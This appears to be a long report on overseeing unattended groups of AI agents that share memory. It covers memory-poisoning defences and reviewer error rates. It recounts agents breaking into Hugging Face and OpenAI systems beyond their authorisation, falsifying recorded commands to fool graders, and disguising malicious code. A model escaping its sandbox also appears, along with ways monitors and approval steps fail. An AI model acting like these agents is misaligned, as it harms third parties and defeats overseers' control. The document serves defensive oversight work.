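DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

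DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is what the planning model did. If two runs have the same DT, they also have the same Beh, so hidden text can affect the planning model only through something that appears in the record.

Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both properties for the core of the single-user system. For the part that lets users share entries, the evidence is simulation and proofs written for human readers. An approved value can be false even when both properties hold. Both assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters a stored item and displays it faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that each approval reflects what the user wants, which a model acting as reviewer can misjudge.

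A proof about a design doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. Jiang and colleagues found one while testing another defence, meant to block outgoing email once an agent had read untrusted messages. The search tool recorded the reading in one place, but the email tool checked another. Four attacks succeeded in the benchmark.

The same benchmark plants malicious emails in an agent's memory and tests whether the agent later sends private data to the attacker. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT and a gate that approved everything, 0% to 10% succeeded for the four main models, so much of the protection came from the separation rather than the reviewer. When a model reviewed requests, no attack succeeded, but when the reviewer was the agent's own model, it also rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests.

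### Whether agents can check one another

A person can approve only as many entries as they have time to read, so an unattended group would need agents to do most of the checking. Suppose three agents must all confirm each entry, and each wrongly confirms 20% of false entries. Together they would accept 0.8% of false entries (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always err together, which is no better than a single check. Copies of one model may make nearly the same errors, since text that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

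Real checkers probably fall in between. If the three effectively make a single decision in a share c of cases, they accept a false entry with probability 0.2c + 0.008(1 − c). The last column below assumes that 1% of the notebook's 1,152 daily entries are false.

| Share of cases decided together (c) | False entries that pass all three checks | False entries accepted in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 3 |
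| 10% | 2.7% | 9 |
| 25% | 5.6% | 19 |
| 50% | 10.4% | 36 |
| 100% | 20% | 69 |

Even a little overlap removes much of the benefit, and adding more checkers cannot restore it. At c = 25%, going from three checkers to ten would lower the rate only from 5.6% to 5.0%.

Requiring all three checkers to agree also keeps out some true entries. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true entries, independently of the others, the group rejects 27% of them. A majority vote would reduce that to 2.8%, but it would let through 10.4% of false entries instead of 0.8%, assuming those errors are also independent.

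The owner can make the checkers' errors more independent by using models from different companies and giving each checker the original source instead of the writer's summary. Because apparent agreement sways agents, each checker should decide before it sees the other verdicts. Ding and colleagues cite work on agents that judge their own runs and store lessons that are consistent but wrong. The proposed remedy is to have different agents write and judge. Checkers built on different models will still make the same mistake if the only source they can find is the same misleading page.

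An owner can measure how much two checkers' errors overlap by giving both the same 100 entries known to be false, in a disposable copy of the notebook. If each checker wrongly confirms 20 entries and their errors are independent, they should have about 4 of those entries in common. If they have 15 in common, the second checker adds little.

### What PerMIT's simulation found

In the shared version of PerMIT, every approval also counts as an endorsement of the entry. After ten endorsements from different users or agents, the entry becomes "community-confirmed" for that tool, and later users can skip the gate. A rejection can freeze the entry and send it to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it.

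Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry is accepted. In their main example, the attacker controls two identities, one of which can sit on the panel, and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry 60% of the time. The entry can collect ten endorsements if eight honest reviewers in a row miss the problem, with a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. Otherwise, at least 19 of the panel's 30 honest members must accept it, with a probability of 0.83%. The two probabilities add up to a limit of about 0.9% per attempt.

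Most of that limit comes from the panel, so asking for more than ten endorsements would hardly lower it. The limit depends much more on how often reviewers catch poisoned entries. By the same formula, it is about 10% if they catch half and about 0.02% if they catch 70%.

None of the attack strategies exceeded the limit in five billion simulated attempts, but the simulation generated verdicts at fixed rates instead of using real models. The formula also assumes that a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a poisoned entry after all earlier reviewers have missed it. That is unlikely if the reviewers are copies of one model and the entry exploits a weakness they share. When Jiang and colleagues correlated the simulated verdicts, more poisoned entries got through, and the panel also removed more good ones.

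### A knowledge base built without people

Jiang and colleagues also ran PerMIT with real models. Groups of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents worked through simulated customer-support tasks for a telecoms company, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries, with no human reviewers. Each group used a single model family for every role, so agents only reviewed entries written by models from their own family.

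The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct attacks, and none became community-confirmed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 22%. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to the reviewers, and the count doesn't show whether an agent used one of the entries while it had fewer than ten endorsements. A plausible false claim about a product would be harder to spot than a direct attack.

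New agents then attempted 24 tasks they had not seen before, twice each. The table shows the average scores of agents using knowledge from the groups of 90, where 1 is a perfect result.

| Model | No shared knowledge | Confirmed entries only | All shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 (48 entries) | 0.88 (71 entries) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 (64 entries) | 0.90 (66 entries) |
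| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 (45 entries) | 1.00 (70 entries) |

Across all group sizes, confirmed entries clearly helped Sonnet and Kimi, but GLM-5 had little room to improve. Agents that received all entries, including unconfirmed ones, scored highest with all three models, so the filter probably removed some useful knowledge. The comparison did not measure how well the unfiltered collection resists attacks.

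These thresholds wouldn't suit the notebook. A group of 12 can never supply 20 acceptances or 12 further rejections, so one rejection could freeze an entry permanently. Lower thresholds give weaker protection. If three endorsements were enough and one agent were compromised, a bad entry would need only two honest agents to endorse it by mistake. At a 60% detection rate, the probability that both would miss the problem is 16%.

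### One false entry in the notebook

Suppose one of the 12 agents reads a reseller's web page at 09:00 on Monday and writes in the notebook that the manufacturer has stopped making the A7 pump. This is false. By 09:30, the other 11 agents have all woken and may have read it. One emails a client to recommend the more expensive B2. That night, a summary of the day's notes lists the A7 as unavailable. On Tuesday, another agent reads the summary and writes a procedure to use the B2 in all small systems, and a third follows it and orders six B2s.

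On Thursday morning, the client points out that the A7 is still on sale. The group has written about 3,456 entries since the mistake. The owner deletes the original entry, but the summary, the procedure, the email and the order remain. A search for "A7" finds the summary and the email but misses the procedure and the order, which mention only the B2.

The safeguards described so far might not have caught this entry. A consistency check would have accepted it unless the core facts covered the A7, and a seven-day limit would not have removed it by Thursday. Three checkers reading the same reseller's page might all have confirmed it.

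The rules on use would have done more. Under them, the entry would have counted only as evidence because it was a claim from a web page, and the owner would have had to approve the procedure. Without the procedure, the order would probably not have followed. The email could still have gone out, because it needed only a plausible claim.

### Withdrawing an entry and what came from it

Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted fact can survive in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and learned procedures. The owner can find these copies only if each entry links to its sources and each action links to the entries that justified it.

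| Item | Came from | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the A7 | The reseller's page | Mark it as withdrawn and give the reason |
| Nightly summary | The claim and other entries | Write it again without the claim |
| Procedure for small systems | The summary | Disable it |
| Email to the client | The claim | Send a correction |
| Order for six pumps | The procedure | Cancel it or return the pumps |

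The order of the steps matters. In a method that Ding and colleagues cite, the program first blocks everything derived from the bad entry, then releases each item only after it passes a new check. If the owner instead deleted the claim and then worked slowly through the rest, the next agent to wake could copy the claim from the summary into a new entry.

Leaving a withdrawal marker also helps if an agent revisits the reseller's page, because the program can recognise the claim and refuse it. Personal data, however, should sit in a separate file that the owner can delete, because a permanent log like the one in SSGM makes it hard to erase a client's details on request.

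Deciding what counts as a link is harder. If the program linked each new entry to everything its agent had read, the claim about the A7 would have 22 descendants within half an hour, two from each of the other eleven agents. Soon almost every new entry would descend from it. If agents instead name the entries they relied on, there are fewer links, but an agent may leave one out. The program can record both kinds of link. The owner then withdraws the items with named links and searches the longer list for any others whose links the agents left out.

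Restoring yesterday's copy of the shared memory doesn't cancel an order that has already been placed, and can even cause a second one. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restarted from an earlier state words its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new. The program should keep a list of completed payments, orders and messages outside the restored memory. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back, and some of those cover only the agent's own notes.

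### A rich memory or a small one

The main argument for a large shared memory is that agents learn from one another, as the telecoms scores suggest. One agent can also finish what another started, and a single notebook is easier to monitor than twelve private memories. An official notebook might also have given OpenAI's agents less reason to improvise a message board, although nobody has tested this.

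The argument for a small memory is that most stored material adds risk but little knowledge. In a banking version of the test by Jiang and colleagues, shared entries did not measurably help, apparently because the agents could already look up the documents they needed. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a memory that a model kept rewriting was useful at first but later made the agent perform worse than with no memory. In another study they cite, keeping the recent history in view worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. A small memory also leaves fewer copies to find when something has to be withdrawn.

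Whether the agents could easily get the information again explains much of this disagreement. The telecoms agents had learned things by trial and error that no manual contained, whereas the banking agents mostly stored what was already in the files. Ding and colleagues also accept that disposable notes don't need elaborate rules, and apply their demands only to information that agents both keep and act on.

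The notebook's owner could therefore let ordinary entries expire after a day, save links to documents instead of copies, and keep only lessons that would be hard to learn again. At ten lessons a day, the notebook would hold about 2,050 entries after 90 days, compared with 103,680 if nothing expired. A person could also read ten new lessons a day, but could hardly read all 1,152 daily entries.

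## Judging how bad the outcome could be

A person can read ten new lessons a day, but how much a group of agents needs that review depends on what the agents could do with a bad lesson. The approver, who decides whether the group may run, therefore has to judge the worst plausible outcome before deciding how much review to require. A wrong summary of a research paper may waste an afternoon, while a wrong command on a live payment system could cost customers money within minutes.

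The argument that some unattended groups could do severe harm has four premises:

1. A shared record outlives any single run, so stopping an agent does not stop its project.
2. Later agents take up aims that they find in the record.
3. Unattended runs leave the agents time to act before anyone looks.
4. The agents have the access and skill to do serious damage.

If all four hold, an owner can lose control of a group of agents, meaning the owner can't stop or correct it before it does serious harm, even though no agent planned this from the start. This argument assumes only that agents keep trying to finish their tasks and leave notes for one another, unlike an older worry about a single AI system that hides its goals and waits for an opportunity.

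### What remains after the agents stop

The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence against the first premise. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as its most important coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The end of their runs probably slowed the project, although the agents had also found nothing useful about how the scoring worked.

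On 13 July, the remaining agents went back to attacking OpenAI's package store and obtained administrator credentials. According to OpenAI, the damage spread beyond the package store on 19 July, when another model's agents reused the old keys. Agents that day gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's computers and created connections that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet.

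Stopping agents therefore removes the workers and whoever was coordinating them, but leaves tools, keys and instructions for whichever agent wakes next.

### Why agents joined in

The best evidence for the second premise comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons in these agents' transcripts, allowing several per agent. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

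If the labels are roughly right, most agents took up the attack because it seemed to serve the task they already had. If so, an agent that is stuck is the most likely to join an attack because of a note in a shared record. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents held back, but this did not prevent the break-in. One concluded that another agent's datasets were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that objected had itself found working Hugging Face credentials and developed the first malicious dataset.

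OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of conditions: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Its own review of past training weakens this claim, because serious unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

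The three conditions are not rare in an office either. An expired password can make a task impossible, a heartbeat returns the agent to the task every half hour, and a shared notebook is meant for passing messages between agents. A group of office agents would normally have neither the July agents' hacking assignment nor their very large budgets. It may be fair to call the July agents' behavior an outlier, but the word fits their starting conditions less well.

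When agents wake often, a risk that seems negligible for one wake-up may be too high over a year. The group of 12 wakes 210,240 times a year. If each wake-up had an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a serious incident, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 19%. Nobody knows the real chance per wake-up.

### What Moltbook adds

Moltbook caused alarm in early 2026 because agents' public posts seemed to show them forming aims of their own. *Agents Unleashed* traces the posts to prompts or to the descriptions that owners had written in their agents' memory files, and considers them little different from what language models have produced since GPT-3. Ma's warning about human-written posts and the doubts about the account figures also suggest that Moltbook was less alarming than it first appeared.

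These objections are sound. If an owner describes an agent as a revolutionary and it posts a manifesto, we learn little from the post about what agents would do unprompted. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents invent dangerous aims.

But the second premise doesn't require them to, because an agent can also take up an aim that a person has put in the record. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher wrote the "constitution" that led the agent Ash to remove people from a chat server. Moltbook's security problems were also real, whoever wrote the posts. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the site exposed millions of API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach online services, and data-stealing add-ons spread among OpenClaw users.

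### Time to act

OpenAI reports that its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. If a reviewer checks a group once every 24 hours and a similar attack begins at a random time, there is a 46% chance that the next check is more than 13 hours away, so the agents could finish before anyone looks. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the group of 12 would wake 1,512 times.

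OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents tried to deceive the automated graders, and they were open about it in their reasoning. If so, a person who had checked in time could have seen the deception.

Wijk and colleagues broadly agree. They searched for agents' reasoning about hiding from people and found only rare, weak examples. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary network diagnostics. In another, an agent chose one stolen login over others because the account looked more established and so more likely to get approval.

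The agents had little reason to hide from people, because no one was watching, but the methods they developed to fool a scoring program could also mislead a human reader. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a tool call in which an agent had falsified the recorded command or its output. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind. They could not rule out subtler falsification, partly because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

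The agents also didn't alert anyone. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." An owner can give agents on a timer a way to reach a person and make reporting part of their task, though neither step guarantees that they will report a problem.

### Access, skill and missing safeguards

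The July agents started with little access and built it up together. One agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, which gave every agent there the same access. Others turned a way of reading files into a way of running commands, then used the credentials they found on one machine to reach the next.

The known damage was smaller than it could have been. Agents changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never became part of a release. They also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. If either change had gone further, the agents' code could have reached systems they had not broken into.

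An internal research model was behind most of the attack, but an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, also reproduced one of the methods and ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. Both models ran with reduced safeguards.

In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote that the incident showed only a kind of upper bound, since guardrails in the released product might have prevented it. He still found it disconcerting that the systems could do this at all.

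His objection is strongest for an owner who uses a product with its safeguards in place. But some of the safeguards OpenAI credits are OpenAI's own program and standing instructions, so an owner who runs the same model in other software has to supply an equivalent.

A filter for cyberattacks will also catch little when an agent uses a login its owner gave it. An agent can misread a note and delete the wrong customer records without any hacking skill, and its command may look like ordinary work. The fourth premise is therefore true from the first day for groups with powerful logins.

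### Halfway to a takeover, or an ordinary failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave her personal view of the attack in an essay at the end of August. She had found more than a thousand agents working together on projects that continued from one agent's run to the next, when she had expected a few that had broken out separately and gone looking for answer keys. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved single agents that edited tests or opened answer files.

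The takeover she describes would begin inside an AI company. If agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness increased by this much again, they might try hard to keep a hidden group of runs going there, which she calls a rogue deployment. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the hidden ones might come to control how it develops later systems, which governments and armed forces might depend on by then.

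Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up a rogue deployment. She calls the later steps plausible but gives no date for them, and her 50% is an estimate of how far things have come, not of the probability of a takeover. She also acknowledges that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been sneaky if they had focused on human investigators. The next incident may therefore give a less clear warning.

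How bad the outcome could be depends largely on whether future agents will pursue an aim that outlasts their tasks. The July agents showed little sign of such an aim, since they were trying to pass a test and some gave up their own runs to help others pass. But their project had already outlasted individual runs.

Other commentators saw an ordinary security failure. Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that no agent had gone rogue, because the test exists to find out whether AI systems can do this sort of thing. He thought the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs.

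The targets also made the attack easier. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the models reached credentials for four accounts on four services. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said of some of these that "the front door was left open". Willison (2026) quotes Martin Alderson as saying that Hugging Face has unusually many openings for an attacker because its business involves running other people's models and code.

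Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found OpenAI's way of telling the story the most revealing part, because the company's disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

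Most of these comments predate the reports of 26 August, so they don't reflect what those reports revealed about the message board and the hundreds of agents involved. Newport is right that the test called for hacking, but its instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server" and that Hugging Face's systems were outside that permission.

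The two readings are compatible. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded the security start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. The ordinary explanation offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to approve such agents, because shared logins, exposed passwords and ignored warnings are common. An accident that needs only these and a capable model could happen in many places.

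A group of office agents can't train new models, so it can't take over by the route Cotra describes. The approver can assess what the group could damage with its current access without settling that dispute.

### Two versions of the 12-agent group

Suppose one group of agents only summarises research papers, while another maintains a company's website and customer database. The agents in each group wake every 30 minutes and share a notebook.

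| Question | Summarises papers | Can change live systems |
|---|---|---|
| What can a run change outside the group's own system? | Nothing, if papers arrive as files and the notebook is the only place to write | The website, customer records and outgoing messages |
| Which credentials can the agents use or find? | A login that can only read the papers | Logins for the servers, the database and the payment service |
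| Which actions can nobody reverse? | None inside the system, since the owner can delete a bad summary | Payments, sent messages and the deletion of data without a backup |
| What can 12 agents do before anyone looks? | Fill the notebook with bad summaries | Repeat a harmful change across many customers |

The answers have to come from the permissions the program enforces, because an instruction to summarise papers doesn't remove any access. If the agents fetch papers from the open web or install software from a shared store, they may have other places to write, as OpenAI's agents did. If either route exists, the group wouldn't count as low-stakes until the owner had closed it.

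With those routes closed, the worst plausible outcome for the first version is that someone relies on a false summary. That could still be serious if a doctor used one to choose a dose. But the harm would depend on a person's decision, and that person could check the original paper first.

For the second version, the approver can put a rough upper limit on some kinds of damage. If the program lets each run change at most three customer records, the group can change 1,728 records in a day and 4,536 between Friday evening and Monday morning. With a complete backup, the owner can restore them, but customers may already have acted on the wrong information. If one of the logins can also delete the backup, the three-record limit no longer describes the worst case.

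The number of agents matters less than what they can access. One agent with an administrator's login can do more damage than a hundred that can only read. Adding agents does make it more likely that one will find a stray password or misread an entry, and the shared memory then passes the password or the mistake to the others. So the approver should judge the group by its members' combined access. If eleven agents summarise papers and the twelfth can change live systems, the whole group is high-stakes, because the twelfth reads what the other eleven write.

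## Placing human review where it can keep up

The group of agents that can change live systems needs a person to review its work. But one person can't review everything 12 agents do around the clock, so the owner has to decide which parts a person will see and what will protect the rest.

### The reading load

The 12 agents write 1,152 entries each day. At one minute per entry, reading them all takes 19.2 hours, which is more than two people can do in eight-hour days.

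A random 5% sample contains about 58 entries and takes about an hour to review, but it misses any given bad entry 95% of the time. If the agents write ten bad entries in a day, the sample has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one. The reader also has to recognise it, and a reader who notices half of the bad entries they see has only a 22% chance of catching any of the ten.

A sample is more useful for estimating how common bad entries are. If all 58 sampled entries are fine, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 5%, or nearly 60 a day. After a week of clean samples, the upper limit falls to about 0.7%, which is eight or nine a day.

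Delay matters as well. If agents read the notebook every time they wake and review comes a day late, the 11 other agents will have read a bad entry 528 times (two wake-ups an hour for 24 hours). Each hour of delay adds 22 readings. A reviewer who splits a daily hour of review into six ten-minute sittings, one every four hours, cuts the maximum to 88.

Having the agents write less helps more than either change. If the owner limits them to ten lessons a day, a person can read them all in ten minutes.

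### What each point of review can prevent

A person can review an action before it happens, an entry before other agents read it, or the record afterwards.

| When the person looks | What this can prevent | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The action itself | The agent waits, perhaps overnight | Bad entries, and harmful actions that look routine |
| Before other agents read an entry | The spread of a bad entry | Useful entries arrive late, and reading them all takes 19.2 hours a day | Convincing false claims, and anything the agent does without writing an entry |
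| Afterwards | Further harm from the same cause | Reading time, but no waiting | Everything that happened before the person looked |

The first two kinds of review delay the agents' work. If the owner clears the queue at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and requests arrive evenly through the day and night, the average wait is 6 hours and 40 minutes. A reminder to a client can usually wait that long, but a repair to a broken website may not be able to. The program also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Overnight, the safe rule is to refuse them, because otherwise an agent could get approval by asking when everyone is asleep.

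Reviewers can trace a mistake across several runs only after those runs have finished. They need the full transcripts to do this, because the chat window can hide what happened during heartbeats.

### How people respond to approval requests

An approval request offers little protection if people approve it without reading. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that approving it had no effect.

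Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was making automated review the default. But its usage data suggest the same thing. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, although most of these are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them.

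People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and took about eight seconds per decision.

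In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which may have kept people alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. An owner whose agents mostly make harmless requests is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

For another group in Yan's experiment, a model checked the actions first. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the participants still approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action, though Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment.

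An owner who already knows the agents should never make a certain kind of payment should have the program forbid it. Having the program ask for approval only postpones the decision to a time when the person asked may be busy.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

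Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in the 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* also described skipping review under time pressure. A hundred past approvals are therefore weak evidence that the owner wants to allow an action permanently.

The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request did not make clear what the command would do.

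A request for approval should state what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it. The owner can judge a request that reads "Delete 340 customer records, no backup", but not one that gives only the name of a script.

### Dividing an hour of attention

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that human oversight is nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They recommend automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and checking high-risk ones through an independent channel. Readers can use the questions about stakes in the previous section to decide which actions belong in each group.

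If the owner of the 12 agents has an hour a day, it might be divided like this. The numbers are only an example.

| What the owner reviews | Items a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that nobody can reverse | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Entries that give instructions | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Random sample of other entries | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Warnings and unusual changes | Varies | Varies | 10 |

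The program holds the items in the first two rows until the owner decides. The random sample now covers only 1.4% of the other entries, so the chance that it contains any of ten bad entries falls from 40% to 13%. But a person sees every new procedure before any agent can follow it. This is worthwhile if a bad instruction does much more damage than a bad fact, as it usually would in the group that can change live systems. For the group that only summarises papers, the owner could spend most of the hour on the sample.

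Requests from one agent to another are also instructions, and there may be too many to hold them all for human review. The program can let routine requests through and hold those that would start a new kind of task.

The owner should review more when the volume or the topic changes. If a day has 2,000 entries instead of the usual 1,152, the owner should find out why. A new topic can be a sign of trouble before the volume changes. According to OpenAI, agents on the July message board began asking for material from Hugging Face on 8 July, three days before the break-in. A program that listed company names new to the board could have pointed a reader to those messages.

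A new model, tool or checklist also justifies a larger sample for a week or two. If the owner has no extra time, the agents can wake less often during that period.

The queue of held items needs a limit. If the owner can decide on 14 items a day and the agents add 18, the backlog grows by four a day and reaches 120 after a month, which is more than eight days' work. The owner will then be tempted to approve everything at once. To keep the agents from outpacing the owner, a program can pause the tasks that produce held items when, say, 20 are waiting.

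The owner can also test reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a request that they should reject and that does nothing if approved. Reviewers should know that such tests happen. If a reviewer approves most of the test requests, the owner needs to change what is sent for review or send less of it.

### Using a model as the reviewer

When people can't keep up, a second model can review the agents' proposed actions. This substitute for human review has different weaknesses, and an owner who relies on it should not describe the actions as approved by a person.

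*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files and edit certain folders freely. If it requests an action outside those limits, a separate model approves or denies the request based on the user's intent and the action's likely effect.

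In their example from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each wake-up in the group of 12 involved 20 actions and the same proportions held, the reviewing model would handle about 830 requests a day and the owner would answer three or four. The proportions will vary between systems, but a person could consider three or four requests a day carefully.

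On artificial test cases, the reviewing model denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached on its own and 99.3% of those caused by instructions hidden in outside material. If a group of agents tried one overreaching action a week, a reviewer with the 90.3% denial rate would approve about five a year.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's study, or 89%. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the automated reviewer and a tired person would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. A person who sees three requests a day, each with a clear explanation, might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

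Anthropic also compared real-use sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the sessions.

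Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found misses when it tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. The attacks were meant to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is foolproof. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and that testers had misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

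If agents share a notebook in a folder they may edit, a reviewer like OpenAI's will see none of the 1,152 daily entries, because writing them doesn't cross the sandbox boundary. The owner can move the notebook outside the sandbox so that each new entry needs approval. Even then, a reviewer model that looks for dangerous actions would probably accept a plausible false claim, such as the one about the A7 pump.

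### What OpenAI's safeguards might have changed in July

OpenAI measured over 100 times fewer break-ins with its products' program and standing instructions than with the simpler instructions it uses for research models. It also ran its reviewing model on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

OpenAI calls both results preliminary. Both are also retrospective, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. It did not give the original rate of break-ins, so readers can't work out how many would remain. The check of old transcripts shows which actions the reviewer would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done next. One early refusal might have ended the project, or the agents might have tried something else.

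OpenAI makes a similar claim about its newer monitoring, in which a model checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff responded to an alert about agents in an earlier run of the cybersecurity test but let that run continue. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

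The owner of the 12 agents could adopt the same rule. The group wakes 24 times an hour, so if the notice and the decision each take 30 minutes, it will wake about 24 times before the pause. For a group that can make payments, the owner might prefer to pause it first and investigate afterwards.

SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI, reported that OpenAI's monitoring would use roughly 20% of the computing power of the models it watches. If the same share applied to tokens, monitoring the 12 agents running in fresh sessions would take between 230,000 and 576,000 tokens a day. Six heartbeats with full conversation history use more than that.

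### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

A reviewer that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful plan made of ordinary steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this happened with a model built to work on its own for very long periods.

OpenAI had let some employees use the model internally under monitoring. In one test, its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The project's guidelines said to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another case, steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

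OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
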